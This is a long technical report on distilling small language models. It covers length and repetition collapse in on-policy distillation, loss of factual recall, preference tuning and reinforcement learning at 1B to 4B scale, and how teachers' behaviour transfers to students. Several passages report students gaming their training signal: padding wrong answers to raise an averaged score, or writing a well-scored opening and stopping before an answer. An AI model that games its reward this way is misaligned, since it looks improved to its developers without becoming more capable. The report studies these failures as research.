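The most widely reported failure of on-policy distillation is that answers suddenly become very long. Luo, Chuang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying OPD*, saw this in all three pairs they trained. Accuracy rose at first, but then, within about 30 steps, nearly every answer began to hit the length limit before finishing. Between 30% and 60% of answers ended in heavy repetition, which had been almost absent, and accuracy on test problems collapsed.

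Distillation can reinforce a student's repetition because repeated text is easy to predict. Suppose a student has written the same sentence several times and assigns a probability of 0.70 to repeating it again and 0.30 to moving on (the numbers are invented). Given the same text, the teacher assigns 0.95 to repeating and 0.05 to moving on. The training signal is log(0.95/0.70) = +0.31 for repeating and log(0.05/0.30) = −1.79 for moving on. Training therefore makes the student more likely to stay in the loop, although the teacher would not have started one itself.

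Repetitive loops have little influence on the student while they are rare. But each update makes them slightly more common, so the next batch of training text contains more of them. After the collapse, repetitive tokens made up about 30% of the text, and their average signal was four to nine times that of other tokens. *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) confirms part of this account by showing that the teacher's signals favoured long, repetitive answers even before training began, although the teacher rarely wrote them.

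A small student may fall into loops more easily, but small size is not the cause. In two of Luo and colleagues' three teacher-student pairs, both models had 7 billion parameters. *SimpleOPD* (2026) reports that length and repetition also grew, and scores fell, in Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which has 35 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion per token.

Mismatched stop tokens can also make the problem worse. A model ends its answer by producing a special token, and base models often use a different one from assistants, as in Gemma 3. If the student uses a token that the teacher never uses, training penalizes the student for ending its answer. *When EOS Tokens Disagree* (2026) describes how this mismatch can push the student's probability of stopping toward zero. A small base model that learns from a larger assistant in the same family could have this problem even though the two share a tokenizer.

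Averaging the signals over an answer also lets a student improve its score by padding a wrong answer, according to *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026). Suppose a wrong argument takes 500 tokens and its signals add up to −100, an average of −0.2. If the student adds 1,500 tokens of padding with signals near zero, the average improves to about −0.05, though the answer is still wrong. The same paper describes the opposite failure, in which a 1.7B student with a 1.7B teacher learned to write an opening that the teacher scored well and then stop before reaching an answer.

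Developers can prevent much of this without changing the teacher. Luo and colleagues raised average accuracy by 7.2% by mixing complete worked solutions into the training and penalising the student for drifting too far from a reference model. *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* reports that it also helps to ignore cut-off answers in training and to start from a student that has been through SFT.

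RLVR does not reward loops in this way, because the program that checks answers gives no reward to one that is cut off before its conclusion. But reinforcement learning can collapse too. *Learning from the Self-future* (2026) describes an 8B model that learned from its own outputs through on-policy distillation and sometimes deteriorated catastrophically after reaching its best score. The paper notes that researchers often see the same in RLVR. In both methods, the model produces its own training text, so further training can reinforce its bad habits. Off-policy distillation avoids this danger because the training text stays fixed.

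### Agreement on the wrong path

The teacher's signal can also stop reflecting a student's mistake once later steps follow from it. In the 17 × 6 example, the teacher penalised "48" but not the total of 108 that followed. If the problem continued, the student might divide 108 by 2 and then add 5, and the teacher's predictions would match the student's at every step. The KL divergence would be close to zero, as it would be for a correct solution, and the student would learn almost nothing from the rest of its answer. RLVR avoids this problem because the program rejects a wrong answer however reasonable the later steps were.

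*Escaping the KL Agreement Trap in On-Policy Distillation* (Xin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) looked for long stretches of very low divergence while distilling Qwen3-8B into two students of roughly 0.7B and 1.6B. In samples of 100 answers from early and late in training, more than 60% had at least one such stretch. The stretches began sooner in the answers from early in training, when the students were weaker. Updates from these stretches matched the overall direction of the student's learning less well than updates from earlier in the answers, and the match did not fully recover in later text.

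The researchers then stopped each answer once the divergence had stayed low for long enough. This cut the average length from 1,480 to 596 tokens and raised average accuracy from 30.3% to 31.1%. Since removing 60% of the text improved accuracy by less than one point, these stretches probably waste computation more than they reduce accuracy. Low divergence can also mean that the student is reasoning correctly, so the rule must sometimes cut off good answers.

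Long answers cause problems even with a good teacher. Li, Zuo and colleagues had a teacher take over unfinished student answers at different points. After 1,000 tokens, the teacher was 37 percentage points more likely than the student to reach the right answer. After 16,000 tokens, the advantage was only 2 points. In their training runs, answer limits of 3,000 and 7,000 tokens worked best, while runs with limits of 10,000 and 15,000 became unstable late in training. The instability began at the ends of the answers and spread toward the beginnings.

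### Skills and facts

Google's scores for its finished Gemma models suggest that small models learn skills more easily than facts. MATH is a set of competition problems, FACTS Grounding tests whether answers are supported by a supplied document, and SimpleQA consists of short factual questions that the model must answer from memory.

| | Gemma 2 27B | Gemma 3 1B | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 3 27B |
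|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 55.6 | 48.0 | 75.6 | 83.8 | 89.0 |
| FACTS Grounding | 62.4 | 36.4 | 70.1 | 75.8 | 74.9 |
| SimpleQA | 9.2 | 2.2 | 4.0 | 6.3 | 10.0 |

Gemma 3 4B beats the much larger Gemma 2 27B by 20 points in mathematics but recalls fewer than half as many facts. Google changed several parts of the recipe between the two generations and used reinforcement learning as well as distillation, so the table can't show what produced the gain in mathematics. Even with these changes, the small models recall far fewer facts than the large ones.

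He, Yen and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of distillation in *Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall*, training 1B models from the open OLMo 2 family with finished OLMo 2 assistants as teachers. When the student started from random weights, moderate distillation improved both reasoning and recall. They then took a student already trained on 4 trillion tokens and trained it on 60 billion more from the same data mixture. Distillation still improved reasoning, but at every setting they tried, recall was lower than with ordinary next-token prediction.

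The table shows their average results on six reasoning tests and three factual recall tests. The last two columns show the same models after SFT, DPO and RLVR.

| Mid-training of the 1B student | Reasoning | Recall | Reasoning after post-training | Recall after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No teacher | 26.1 | 30.3 | 38.5 | 27.5 |
| 7B teacher, forward KL | 36.1 | 29.0 | 45.7 | 27.4 |
| 13B teacher, forward KL | 31.9 | 29.0 | 42.4 | 28.4 |
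| 7B teacher, switch distillation | 44.7 | 29.3 | 50.6 | 28.2 |
| 13B teacher, switch distillation | 42.1 | 29.3 | 48.0 | 28.9 |

Recall drops slightly, by 1.3 points for forward KL, but the loss disappears or reverses after post-training. The gain in reasoning is much larger and lasts. The 7B teacher's students also reasoned better than the 13B teacher's, a sign of the capacity gap, though the 13B teacher's students finished with slightly better recall.

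A teacher usually predicts the next step of a calculation with confidence but is much less certain of a name or a date, so distillation can weaken the student's training on facts. Suppose the training text gives "Marsh" as the founder of a town. The teacher gives "Marsh" a probability of 0.05, and the student gives it almost none. Next-token prediction uses a target of 1, so it raises the student's logit with a push of about 1. If half the loss comes from the teacher, the target falls to 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.525, and the push is about half as strong. He and colleagues measured roughly this reduction for the facts about which the teacher was least certain.

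Early in training, a student is still learning the easier facts, on which teachers are confident. After 4 trillion tokens, the OLMo student had learned 67% of the fifth of facts on which the teacher was most confident, but only 5% of the fifth on which it was least confident. Most of the facts left to learn were therefore ones on which the teacher gives poor guidance. Switch distillation, a proposed remedy, uses the teacher only for the 20% of tokens on which it is most confident and next-token prediction for the rest.

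Distillation caused this loss of recall, since the same 1B model scored higher after training on the same text without a teacher. Before post-training, switch distillation recovered only 0.3 of the 1.3 points lost, so its main benefit was to reasoning. The gap between Gemma 3 1B and 27B on SimpleQA can't be attributed to distillation in the same way, because Google distilled both models. The larger one also trained on seven times as many tokens, so it had more room for facts and more chances to learn them.

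None of these scores separates a confident wrong answer from an admission of ignorance, so they do not show whether distillation increases hallucination. There is good reason to think it could. A teacher that has learned when a town was founded states the year without hedging, and a student trained on such answers learns to state years the same way, even when it has not learned them. On-policy distillation would penalise an invented year, but it would push the student toward the teacher's answer rather than "I don't know", because a teacher that has learned the answer would give it.

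Reinforcement learning would not supply the missing facts either, since it can only strengthen answers the student sometimes gives. But a developer could reward the student for answering "I don't know" to the questions it gets wrong, and that reward would depend on the student's knowledge rather than the teacher's.

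## Do preference tuning and reinforcement learning work when run on small models directly?

Preference tuning and reinforcement learning both improve models of 0.5B to 4B parameters on most of the tasks they target, sometimes by as much as they improve far larger models. The main evidence against using them on small models dates from 2022 and concerns the other abilities a model loses during training.

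### The alignment tax in 2022

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic trained assistants of several sizes. Crowdworkers talked to language models and at each turn picked the more helpful of two responses, or the more harmful one when their job was to provoke bad behaviour. The researchers used these choices for RLHF, then tested the assistants on seven sets of questions about language, common sense and general knowledge.

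Bai and colleagues found that RLHF made models with fewer than 13B parameters less accurate when the prompt contained no worked examples, losses they call "severe 'alignment taxes'". The 13B and 52B models improved on the same questions, and when the prompt included examples, they did as well as before. RLHF also raised large models' scores on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, with larger gains for larger models.

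Bai and colleagues think the explanation is partly that larger models are easier to fine-tune and forget less of their earlier training. Their recipe may also have contributed, because unlike Ouyang and colleagues, they did not begin with SFT on example responses or mix pretraining text into the reinforcement learning stage. Small models of that period had also usually been trained on far less text than the trillions of tokens that Meta and Google now use for models with 1B or 2B parameters.

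The seven tests measured how much RLHF reduced the small models' other abilities. A model can lose some of those abilities and still become a better assistant, and checking whether it does requires scores from immediately before and after the preference stage.

### Preference tuning at 1B and 3B

The Allen Institute for AI published such scores for four sizes of OLMo 2. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes the post-training, which follows the institute's Tülu 3 recipe. Each model went through SFT, then DPO, then RLVR on school mathematics, competition mathematics and instructions that a program can check. The table gives the average over ten tests.

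| OLMo 2 model | After SFT | Change from DPO | Change from RLVR | Finished model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 36.9 | +3.7 | +2.1 | 42.7 |
| 7B | 51.4 | +4.5 | +0.6 | 56.5 |
| 13B | 56.6 | +5.4 | +1.4 | 63.4 |
| 32B | 61.7 | +7.1 | 0.0 | 68.8 |

DPO seems to help smaller models less, but most of the difference comes from one test, AlpacaEval 2. In this test, a language model chooses between the tested model's answer to an open-ended request and a fixed, stronger model's answer. DPO raised the win rate from 2.4% to 9.5% at 1B and from 11.5% to 38.3% at 13B. On the other nine tests, DPO added an average of 3.3 points at 1B, 3.0 at both 7B and 13B, and 4.8 at 32B.

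Even the AlpacaEval difference is partly an effect of measuring by win rate, because a model that almost always loses can improve a good deal before it starts to win. Inverting the formula that turns a difference in reward into a preference converts these win rates into rewards. By that measure, DPO improved the 1B model's answers by 1.5 points, the 7B's by 1.2, the 13B's by 1.6 and the 32B's by 1.4. These results don't suggest that preference tuning works less well at 1B, although they cover only four models and the institute tuned its training settings separately for different sizes.

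The separate scores for the 1B model show which abilities each stage changed.

| OLMo 2 1B | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (following instructions) | 50.5 | 67.1 | 70.1 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 52.1 | 59.0 | 68.3 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 13.2 | 14.1 | 20.7 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 36.4 | 39.9 | 40.0 |
| PopQA (factual recall) | 12.7 | 12.3 | 12.9 |
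| AlpacaEval 2 (open-ended answers) | 2.4 | 9.5 | 9.1 |
| Safety, average of several tests | 93.2 | 89.9 | 87.6 |

The 17-point gain on IFEval from DPO was the largest at any of the four sizes. General knowledge improved and factual recall barely changed, so these stages caused no visible loss of the kind that Bai and colleagues found. However, Bai and colleagues compared their assistants with base models, while this table starts after SFT, which could already have done some damage. In He, Yen and colleagues' experiment, the 1B student trained without a teacher lost some factual recall over the three stages together, though its reasoning improved.

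The safety score fell by 5.6 points over the two stages. It fell by 7.9 points at 32B and by only 1.3 at 7B, so small size does not explain the drop. The preference data may explain it. OpenAI's GPT-4o rated the responses on helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and instruction following, but not on harmlessness, so DPO did not directly train the models to keep refusing dangerous requests. RLVR rewarded only correct answers and compliance with constraints. The average score still rose, but the drop in safety matters more to a developer that cares about refusals.

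The AI company Hugging Face also kept a preference stage for SmolLM3, its open 3B model. Hugging Face reports pretraining the model on 11.2 trillion tokens and mid-training it on another 140 billion tokens of reasoning text, then applying SFT and anchored preference optimisation (APO). APO is a variant of DPO that limits how far the model drifts from its starting point as it learns to favour the chosen responses. Weights & Biases, which makes software for tracking training runs, reports that Hugging Face then merged the resulting weights with those of an earlier checkpoint to preserve performance on long texts. Preference tuning had apparently weakened that performance, and averaging the weights was a way to repair it with little compute.

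Siri's reconstruction of Llama 3.2 1B's post-training, published by the company Pluralis, used SmolLM3's data and the same APO method. After APO, the model followed 61% of IFEval's prompts when it answered without first writing out its reasoning. Meta's own assistant, made from the same base model, scored 47% in Siri's tests. Siri achieved this alone on one machine, though Meta had finished its model before many of these open recipes and datasets existed.

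The results were different in mathematics, where APO added nothing to Siri's GSM8K score, whereas DPO had added seven points for OLMo 2 1B. The models are about the same size, so the difference probably lies in the data. The Allen Institute had collected preferences in the domains it wanted to improve, while the long examples dropped from Siri's run contained most of the written-out reasoning. Judging DPO at 1B by Siri's run alone would make the method look weaker than it is.

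### Reinforcement learning without prior distillation

The cleanest test of reinforcement learning at small scale starts from a base model that has had neither SFT nor distillation. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) ran this test on ten base models with the same settings. Each run used GRPO on about 8,000 school and competition problems and rewarded only correct answers. The table shows the five general-purpose Qwen2.5 models' average scores on six mathematics tests and their accuracy on the hardest of the six.

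| Qwen2.5 base model | Six-test average, before | After | AIME 2024, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 12.1 | 20.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 1.5B | 18.5 | 36.1 | 0.1 | 4.2 |
| 7B | 40.3 | 55.2 | 0.3 | 15.6 |
| 14B | 43.2 | 56.8 | 3.4 | 14.2 |
| 32B | 45.9 | 61.9 | 4.5 | 27.2 |

Reinforcement learning raised the 1.5B model's average mathematics score by 17.6 points, more than it did for any larger Qwen model. The 0.5B model gained about half as much. Zeng and colleagues found that these two models mainly learned to divide a problem into smaller goals, which they did four or five times as often after training. The larger Qwen models already did this before training. Both small models improved a great deal on ordinary mathematics but very little on AIME competition problems, where the 7B model reached 15.6% from an equally low start.

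Low starting scores can exaggerate such gains, because base models often fail to present an answer at all. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) reports that Qwen2.5 base models score about 60% higher without a chat template, and suggests that Alibaba pretrained them on text that joined questions and answers together. A model that scores badly only because of the prompt format needs very little reinforcement learning to look much better.

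*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) follows the Qwen3-4B base model through 460 steps of GRPO on mathematics. Accuracy on the training problems rose from 7.1% to 50.3%. The share of responses with no valid final answer fell from 40.8% to 2.7%, but most of the improvement came from getting more answers right, since accuracy among responses with a valid final answer rose from 12% to 52%. The median response also grew from 521 to 3,917 tokens, so the model had learned to work at length without copying a teacher's solutions.

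These scores come from training problems, but *Understanding the Synergy between SFT, RLVR, and OPD in LLM Post-Training* (Acikgoz, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect on separate tests. Its 4B Qwen3 base model averaged about 19% over six mathematics tests and one science test. RLVR raised that to 38.5%, and on-policy distillation from a finished 14B model raised the same base model to 33.6% at best. The two runs used different problems, so they don't settle which method is better, but they show that a 4B model can double its score without a teacher's token probabilities.

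The starting model still limits how well reinforcement learning can work. According to *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, extra pretraining on mathematics raised the performance that Llama 3.2 3B could reach through reinforcement learning.

### How a weak model runs out of reward

In GRPO, a response with reward r has the advantage

A = (r − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

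Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. Suppose the model writes eight responses and one is correct. The mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so the correct response has an advantage of +2.65, much larger in size than the −0.38 of each wrong one. If all eight responses are wrong, or all eight are correct, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The model then learns nothing from the eight responses, though each was perhaps thousands of tokens long.

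If the model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, the chance that a group of eight contains both successes and failures is 1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸.

| Chance of solving the problem in one attempt | Groups of eight that teach something |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% |
| 1% | 8% |
| 10% | 57% |
| 30% | 94% |
| 50% | 99% |
| 90% | 57% |

Researchers call this sparse reward. Small models have this problem more often because they fail more often, but the formula depends only on the success rate, not on the number of parameters. Using easier problems therefore fixes it as well as using a bigger model would.

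Mistral 7B, an older base model, got steadily worse results as Zeng and colleagues made the training problems harder. On the hardest set, it rarely earned any reward, and its responses grew longer without becoming more accurate, which the researchers describe as training collapse. Qwen2.5-7B, which has the same number of parameters, did better with hard problems than with easy ones. The 0.5B and 1.5B models in the table above trained without collapsing.

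Strict formatting rules make rewards even scarcer. Zeng and colleagues subtracted a point from any response that did not put its answer in a box, which penalised many correct solutions from models that could not yet follow the instruction. Llama 3.1 8B wrote longer and longer responses under this rule and eventually collapsed. The researchers dropped the rule. They also gave the smallest Qwen models a simpler prompt, because complicated prompts tended to destabilise training in models that follow instructions poorly.

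Distillation removes the shortage of reward by raising the model's success rate, p, before reinforcement learning begins. Qwen2.5-1.5B solved 0.1% of AIME 2024 problems in Zeng and colleagues' tests. A 1.5B model that DeepSeek fine-tuned on text generated by DeepSeek-R1 solves 28.8%. If every problem were equally hard, fewer than 1 in 100 groups would give the first model a training signal, compared with 93 in 100 for the second. The gap is smaller in practice, since problems vary in difficulty and the first model would solve some fairly often.

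A developer can also raise p without a teacher's solutions to the same problems. In Siri's run, much of the increase came from mid-training, so the model was already solving some problems when reinforcement learning started.

### Reinforcement learning after distillation

Most work on reinforcement learning for models below 2B parameters has started from distilled models. An early example was DeepScaleR, which Luo, Tan and colleagues made from DeepSeek's distilled 1.5B model. They used a GRPO-style method on about 40,000 competition problems and raised the response limit from 8,000 to 24,000 tokens during training. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 28.8% to 43.1%, above the 40.0% of OpenAI's o1-preview, and the average over five tests rose from 48.9% to 57.0%.

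Training DeepScaleR took 3,800 GPU hours and cost about $4,500. Luo, Tan and colleagues estimate that repeating DeepSeek-R1's own reinforcement learning on a 1.5B model would take at least 70,000 GPU hours. The 18-fold saving reflects both the distilled starting point and the gradual increase in context length, so we can't tell how much of it came from distillation.

Reinforcement learning on small models had a reputation for being difficult, according to *JustRL* (He, Qu and colleagues, 2025). To keep training stable, other groups added more and more techniques, such as length penalties, staged schedules and settings that changed during training. One project, ProRL-V2, used nine stages. He, Qu and colleagues suspected that much of this was unnecessary, so they trained two distilled 1.5B models, each in a single stage with fixed settings.

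| 1.5B model after reinforcement learning | Nine-test average | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's distilled model, before training | 37.7 | 29.9 |
| DeepScaleR | 44.9 | 40.2 |
| ProRL-V2 | 53.1 | 51.9 |
| JustRL | 54.9 | 52.6 |
| OpenMath-Nemotron, before training | 56.7 | 58.8 |
| JustRL | 64.3 | 69.7 |

The first run lasted 4,380 steps, and accuracy climbed throughout without a collapse or a long plateau. The average response shrank from about 8,000 tokens to between 4,000 and 5,000 without a length penalty. When the researchers added a length penalty and a more forgiving answer checker, the model explored less and ended up worse. The second run used the same settings on a stronger starting model and also improved steadily.

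This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can stay stable for a long time at 1.5B, at least in mathematics. But each run took 32 GPUs about 15 days, or some 11,500 GPU hours, about six times as much as Alibaba needed for on-policy distillation of its 8B model. Every project in He, Qu and colleagues' survey of the area also started from an already distilled model, and there were only three starting models in all, so researchers know much less about 1.5B models in general than you would expect from the number of papers.

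The method of distillation also affects how well later reinforcement learning works. Acikgoz and colleagues prepared 4B Qwen3 models for RLVR with either SFT or on-policy distillation. Among models that started RLVR with similar accuracy, those prepared with on-policy distillation finished higher, and their lead grew with further training. The average variety of the models' next-token predictions, which SFT might have reduced, did not explain the difference. Zeng and colleagues had earlier found that SFT on short worked solutions raised a 24B model's initial accuracy but lowered the accuracy it reached through reinforcement learning.

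Li, Zuo and colleagues found at 1.5B that distilling a model after reinforcement learning can undo the earlier gains. When Acikgoz and colleagues distilled the 14B teacher into the 4B model that had reached 38.5% with RLVR, the smaller model's score fell to 28.4%, even though the teacher scored 3.6 points higher than the student had before distillation.

### Passing the result to a larger model

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (Feng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) shows that a larger model can benefit from reinforcement learning done on a small one. The training therefore does more than correct weaknesses specific to the small model.

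Ordinary distillation fails here because the student would copy the small model's limitations along with its improvements. DeepSeek's distilled 7B model solves 56.7% of AIME 2024, and it fell to around 50% when the researchers distilled it from JustRL, which solves 51.3%. Their alternative, Direct-OPD, uses the small model twice, before and after its reinforcement learning. For a response y to a prompt x, the training signal is

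Δ(y|x) = log π_after(y|x) − log π_before(y|x)

This is positive for responses that reinforcement learning made more likely in the small model and negative for those it made less likely. It is the same hidden reward that ExOPD amplifies, but here the student stays close to its own starting point, π_S, instead of the teacher's. The best student is then proportional to

π_S(y|x) · ( π_after(y|x) / π_before(y|x) )^(1/α)

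where α is the strength of the penalty for drifting from π_S.

Suppose a prompt has one good response and one bad one, and a large student already gives the good one a probability of 0.80 (the numbers are invented). Reinforcement learning has raised the small model's probability for the good response from 0.30 to 0.60. Copying the small model would lower the student's probability to 0.60. Direct-OPD with α equal to 1 instead weights the student's probability for the good response by 0.60/0.30 = 2 and for the bad one by 0.40/0.70 = 0.57. This raises the student's odds of giving the good response from 4:1 to 14:1, a probability of 0.93.

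Feng and colleagues used JustRL and the model it came from to improve three students, two of which were already better than JustRL.

| Student | AIME 2024, before | After Direct-OPD | AIME 2025, before | After Direct-OPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 48.3 | 58.3 | 36.8 | 43.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 72.5 | 77.6 | 65.6 | 68.8 |
| DeepSeek's distilled 7B | 56.7 | 63.1 | 40.5 | 48.8 |

The Qwen3-1.7B run took four hours on eight GPUs. Feng and colleagues compare this with a project that reached a similar score by running reinforcement learning on the same model for at least a week on 32 GPUs. However, the four hours exclude the 15 days of JustRL's training. In a fairer comparison, they trained the small model themselves. Reinforcement learning on the 1.5B model for 1,500 steps, plus the transfer, took about 5,150 GPU hours. Running the same number of steps directly on the 7B model took 10,240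 GPU hours, and the 7B model ended up less accurate.

Training on the first 2,000 tokens of the student's answers worked better than training on 6,000, possibly because the two small models' guidance becomes unreliable late in a long text that neither would have written. The best value of α also differed between pairs of models, so the researchers adjusted it during training. These experiments covered only mathematics, and a small model's preference tuning may not transfer in the same way. Still, they are good evidence that reinforcement learning works at 1.5B, because its results there can improve a 7B model.

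### Larger models behind the small ones

Hardly any of these pipelines is free of larger models, even though the developers ran every stage on the small model itself.

For OLMo 2, the Allen Institute drew the competing responses from a pool of 20 models of various sizes and from its own 7B and 13B models, then used GPT-4o to choose the better ones. Hugging Face used Qwen3-32B to write reasoning examples where its SFT data for SmolLM3 had gaps. Siri reused that data and started from a base model that Meta had already distilled. DeepScaleR and the first JustRL model had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's text before their own training began, and Luo, Tan and colleagues used a Gemini model to extract the answers from the official solutions. Bai and colleagues used human judges, but the responses they compared came mainly from 52B models. A reward model trained on such text may have been poor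 at scoring a much smaller model's responses, which could be another reason for the small models' losses.

Zeng and colleagues came closest to doing without a larger model. They used problems with known answers and a simple rule to assign rewards, so no larger model took part in the reinforcement learning. But Alibaba had pretrained Qwen2.5 on a good deal of synthetic text, and Zeng and colleagues think this is why even the base models could follow instructions and check their own work. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* also trained a Llama 3.2 3B model without SFT, but that model had learned from larger siblings during pretraining.

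Whether a company distils its small models or runs the full pipeline on them, including preference tuning and reinforcement learning, a larger model supplies much of what the small one learns. The two approaches differ in whether the small model also gets feedback on its own attempts from something other than a teacher's probabilities. In models with 1B to 4B parameters, that feedback has repeatedly raised scores in mathematics and instruction following.

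## How much of the teacher's aligned behaviour reaches the student?

The small Qwen3 models follow instructions nearly as well as their teachers down to about 4B parameters, but their open-ended answers fall behind sooner. Refusals matter more for safety, but developers publish much less about them. Distillation can make a student's refusals more like its teacher's, although one version of the training objective produced a student that refused almost everything. In some experiments, students have also picked up traits that were not mentioned in their training text.

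### Instruction following and preferred answers

Only two Qwen3 models, the 32B and the 235B flagship, went through general reinforcement learning, the stage closest to RLHF. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* gives the 32B model's scores before and after that stage, which show what a student could gain from it indirectly. These are the scores with thinking on.

| Qwen3-32B | Before general RL | After general RL |
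|---|---|---|
| IFEval (following instructions) | 78.4 | 85.0 |
| Multi-IF (following instructions in eight languages) | 64.6 | 73.0 |
| Arena-Hard (preferred open-ended answers) | 89.4 | 93.8 |
| CounterFactQA (noticing false premises) | 61.3 | 68.1 |
| ToolUse (calling tools correctly) | 70.4 | 85.5 |

Alibaba built the last two tests itself and reports no student's score on them. Outsiders can't tell whether the small models also got better at using tools, the largest gain in the table, or at noticing false assumptions in questions. Outsiders can compare the whole family on the three public tests. The comparison below includes AIME 2024 as a measure of reasoning.

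| Qwen3 model, thinking on | Own general RL stage | IFEval | Multi-IF | Arena-Hard | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 235B-A22B | Yes | 83.4 | 71.9 | 95.6 | 85.7 |
| 32B | Yes | 85.0 | 73.0 | 93.8 | 81.4 |
| 14B | No | 85.4 | 74.8 | 91.7 | 79.3 |
| 8B | No | 85.0 | 71.2 | 85.8 | 76.0 |
| 4B | No | 81.9 | 66.3 | 76.6 | 73.8 |
| 1.7B | No | 72.5 | 51.2 | 43.1 | 48.3 |
| 0.6B | No | 59.2 | 36.1 | 8.5 | 10.7 |

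The 8B student matches the finished 32B model on IFEval and scores 6.6 points higher than the 32B did before general reinforcement learning. Since the 8B never went through that stage, distillation seems to have given it the benefit. On Arena-Hard, the 8B scores 85.8, which is lower than the 32B scored even before general reinforcement learning, so that benchmark does not support the same conclusion.

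The IFEval result is suggestive but doesn't come from a controlled experiment. A proper control would be a second 8B student distilled from the 32B as it stood before general reinforcement learning, and Alibaba reports no such model. That student might also have scored well above 78.4. The teacher may instead have been the 235B flagship, which scores slightly lower than the 8B on IFEval and higher than the 32B on Arena-Hard. Alibaba also gives no IFEval score for the students between the off-policy and on-policy phases, so either phase could account for most of the students' final performance.

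Comparisons with other companies' models give no sign that skipping the stage lowered the 8B's score on IFEval. With thinking off, the 8B scores 83.0. In the same table, Gemma 3 12B, which was trained with reinforcement learning, scores 80.2, and Llama 3.1 8B, which Meta preference-tuned, scores 75.0.

Arena-Hard scores are win rates, like those of AlpacaEval 2, so the formula relating rewards to preferences can again convert them into rewards. On that scale, general reinforcement learning improved the 32B by 0.6 points. The 8B student is 0.9 points below the finished 32B, the 4B 1.5, the 1.7B 3.0 and the 0.6B 5.1. The 1.7B's shortfall is about five times the 32B's gain from general reinforcement learning.

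Most of that shortfall probably comes from the student's weaker ability rather than its style. From the 4B model to the 1.7B, the AIME score drops by 25 points and the Arena-Hard score by 34, but the IFEval score drops by only 9. If a model gets a user's programming question wrong, a judge will prefer the other answer, however well the model has learned its teacher's style. To find out whether distillation also failed to pass on the style, Alibaba would have to run general reinforcement learning on the 1.7B student and see how much the score rose.

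### Distilling on reasoning alone

DeepSeek's distilled models show that a student can learn to reason like its teacher without picking up much of the teacher's other behaviour. DeepSeek fine-tuned several Qwen and Llama models on text generated by DeepSeek-R1, most of it step-by-step reasoning, and ran no reinforcement learning afterwards.

| Model | IFEval | Arena-Hard | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
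| DeepSeek-R1, the teacher | 83.3 | 92.3 | 79.8 |
| Distilled Llama 70B | 79.3 | 60.6 | 70.0 |
| Distilled Qwen 32B | 72.5 | 60.8 | 72.6 |
| Distilled Qwen 14B | 72.6 | 48.0 | 69.7 |
| Distilled Llama 8B | 59.0 | 17.6 | 50.4 |
| Distilled Qwen 1.5B | 39.9 | 4.5 | 28.9 |

The distilled 32B model scores 91% as high as its teacher, DeepSeek-R1, on AIME but only 66% as high on Arena-Hard. Qwen3-4B has an eighth as many parameters as the distilled model and about the same AIME score, yet it beats that model by 16 points on Arena-Hard and 9 on IFEval. A lack of capacity therefore can't explain why the 32B model falls so far short of its teacher on open-ended requests.

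The most likely explanation is the training data. Alibaba's off-policy phase included answers the teachers generated with thinking both on and off, which would have covered more ordinary requests. But Alibaba also used newer base models and added an on-policy phase, and either could explain part of the difference.

None of the scores in the table measures how the student responds to harmful requests. Training data that is mostly mathematics and code contains few examples of the teacher refusing, so the student's refusals could lag at least as far behind the teacher's as its Arena-Hard score does.

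### A small model that kept reinforcement learning

Google trained Gemma 3 1B with both distillation and reinforcement learning. The model's size is between those of Qwen3's two smallest students. The Qwen team tested all three with thinking off.

| | Qwen3-0.6B | Gemma 3 1B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 54.5 | 54.5 | 68.2 |
| Arena-Hard | 6.5 | 17.8 | 36.9 |
| Creative Writing v3 | 28.4 | 52.8 | 43.6 |
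| WritingBench | 5.13 | 5.18 | 6.54 |
| MATH-500 | 55.2 | 46.4 | 73.0 |

Gemma 3 1B does worse than the smaller Qwen model in mathematics but much better on Arena-Hard, and it beats the larger Qwen model in creative writing. This would be expected if reinforcement learning from human feedback had taught Gemma to write answers people like. That training did not help Gemma on IFEval, where it only ties with a model 60% of its size.

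The evidence is weak because the two companies differ in nearly everything else, including their pretraining text and their teachers. Google's models may just be better at writing fiction, since Gemma 3 27B also beats Qwen3-32B in creative writing, by 82.0 to 78.3, even though both went through reinforcement learning. But the lead is larger among smaller models. Gemma 3 12B scores 79.9 to Qwen3-14B's 73.1, and Gemma 3 1B nearly matches Qwen3-4B, which scores 53.6. Qwen3's distilled students get worse at creative writing quickly as their size decreases, and a preference stage of their own might have slowed that decline.

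### Restoring behaviour that later training erased

Thinking Machines used distillation to restore instruction following in a model that had lost it. Its engineers wanted an assistant that knew the company's internal documents, so they trained Qwen3-8B further on them. They then measured how well the model answered questions about the documents and how well it still followed instructions.

| Qwen3-8B | Questions about the documents | IFEval |
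|---|---|---|
| As released | 18 | 85 |
| After training on documents only | 43 | 45 |
| After training on 70% documents and 30% chat | 36 | 79 |
| The 70/30 model after on-policy distillation | 41 | 83 |

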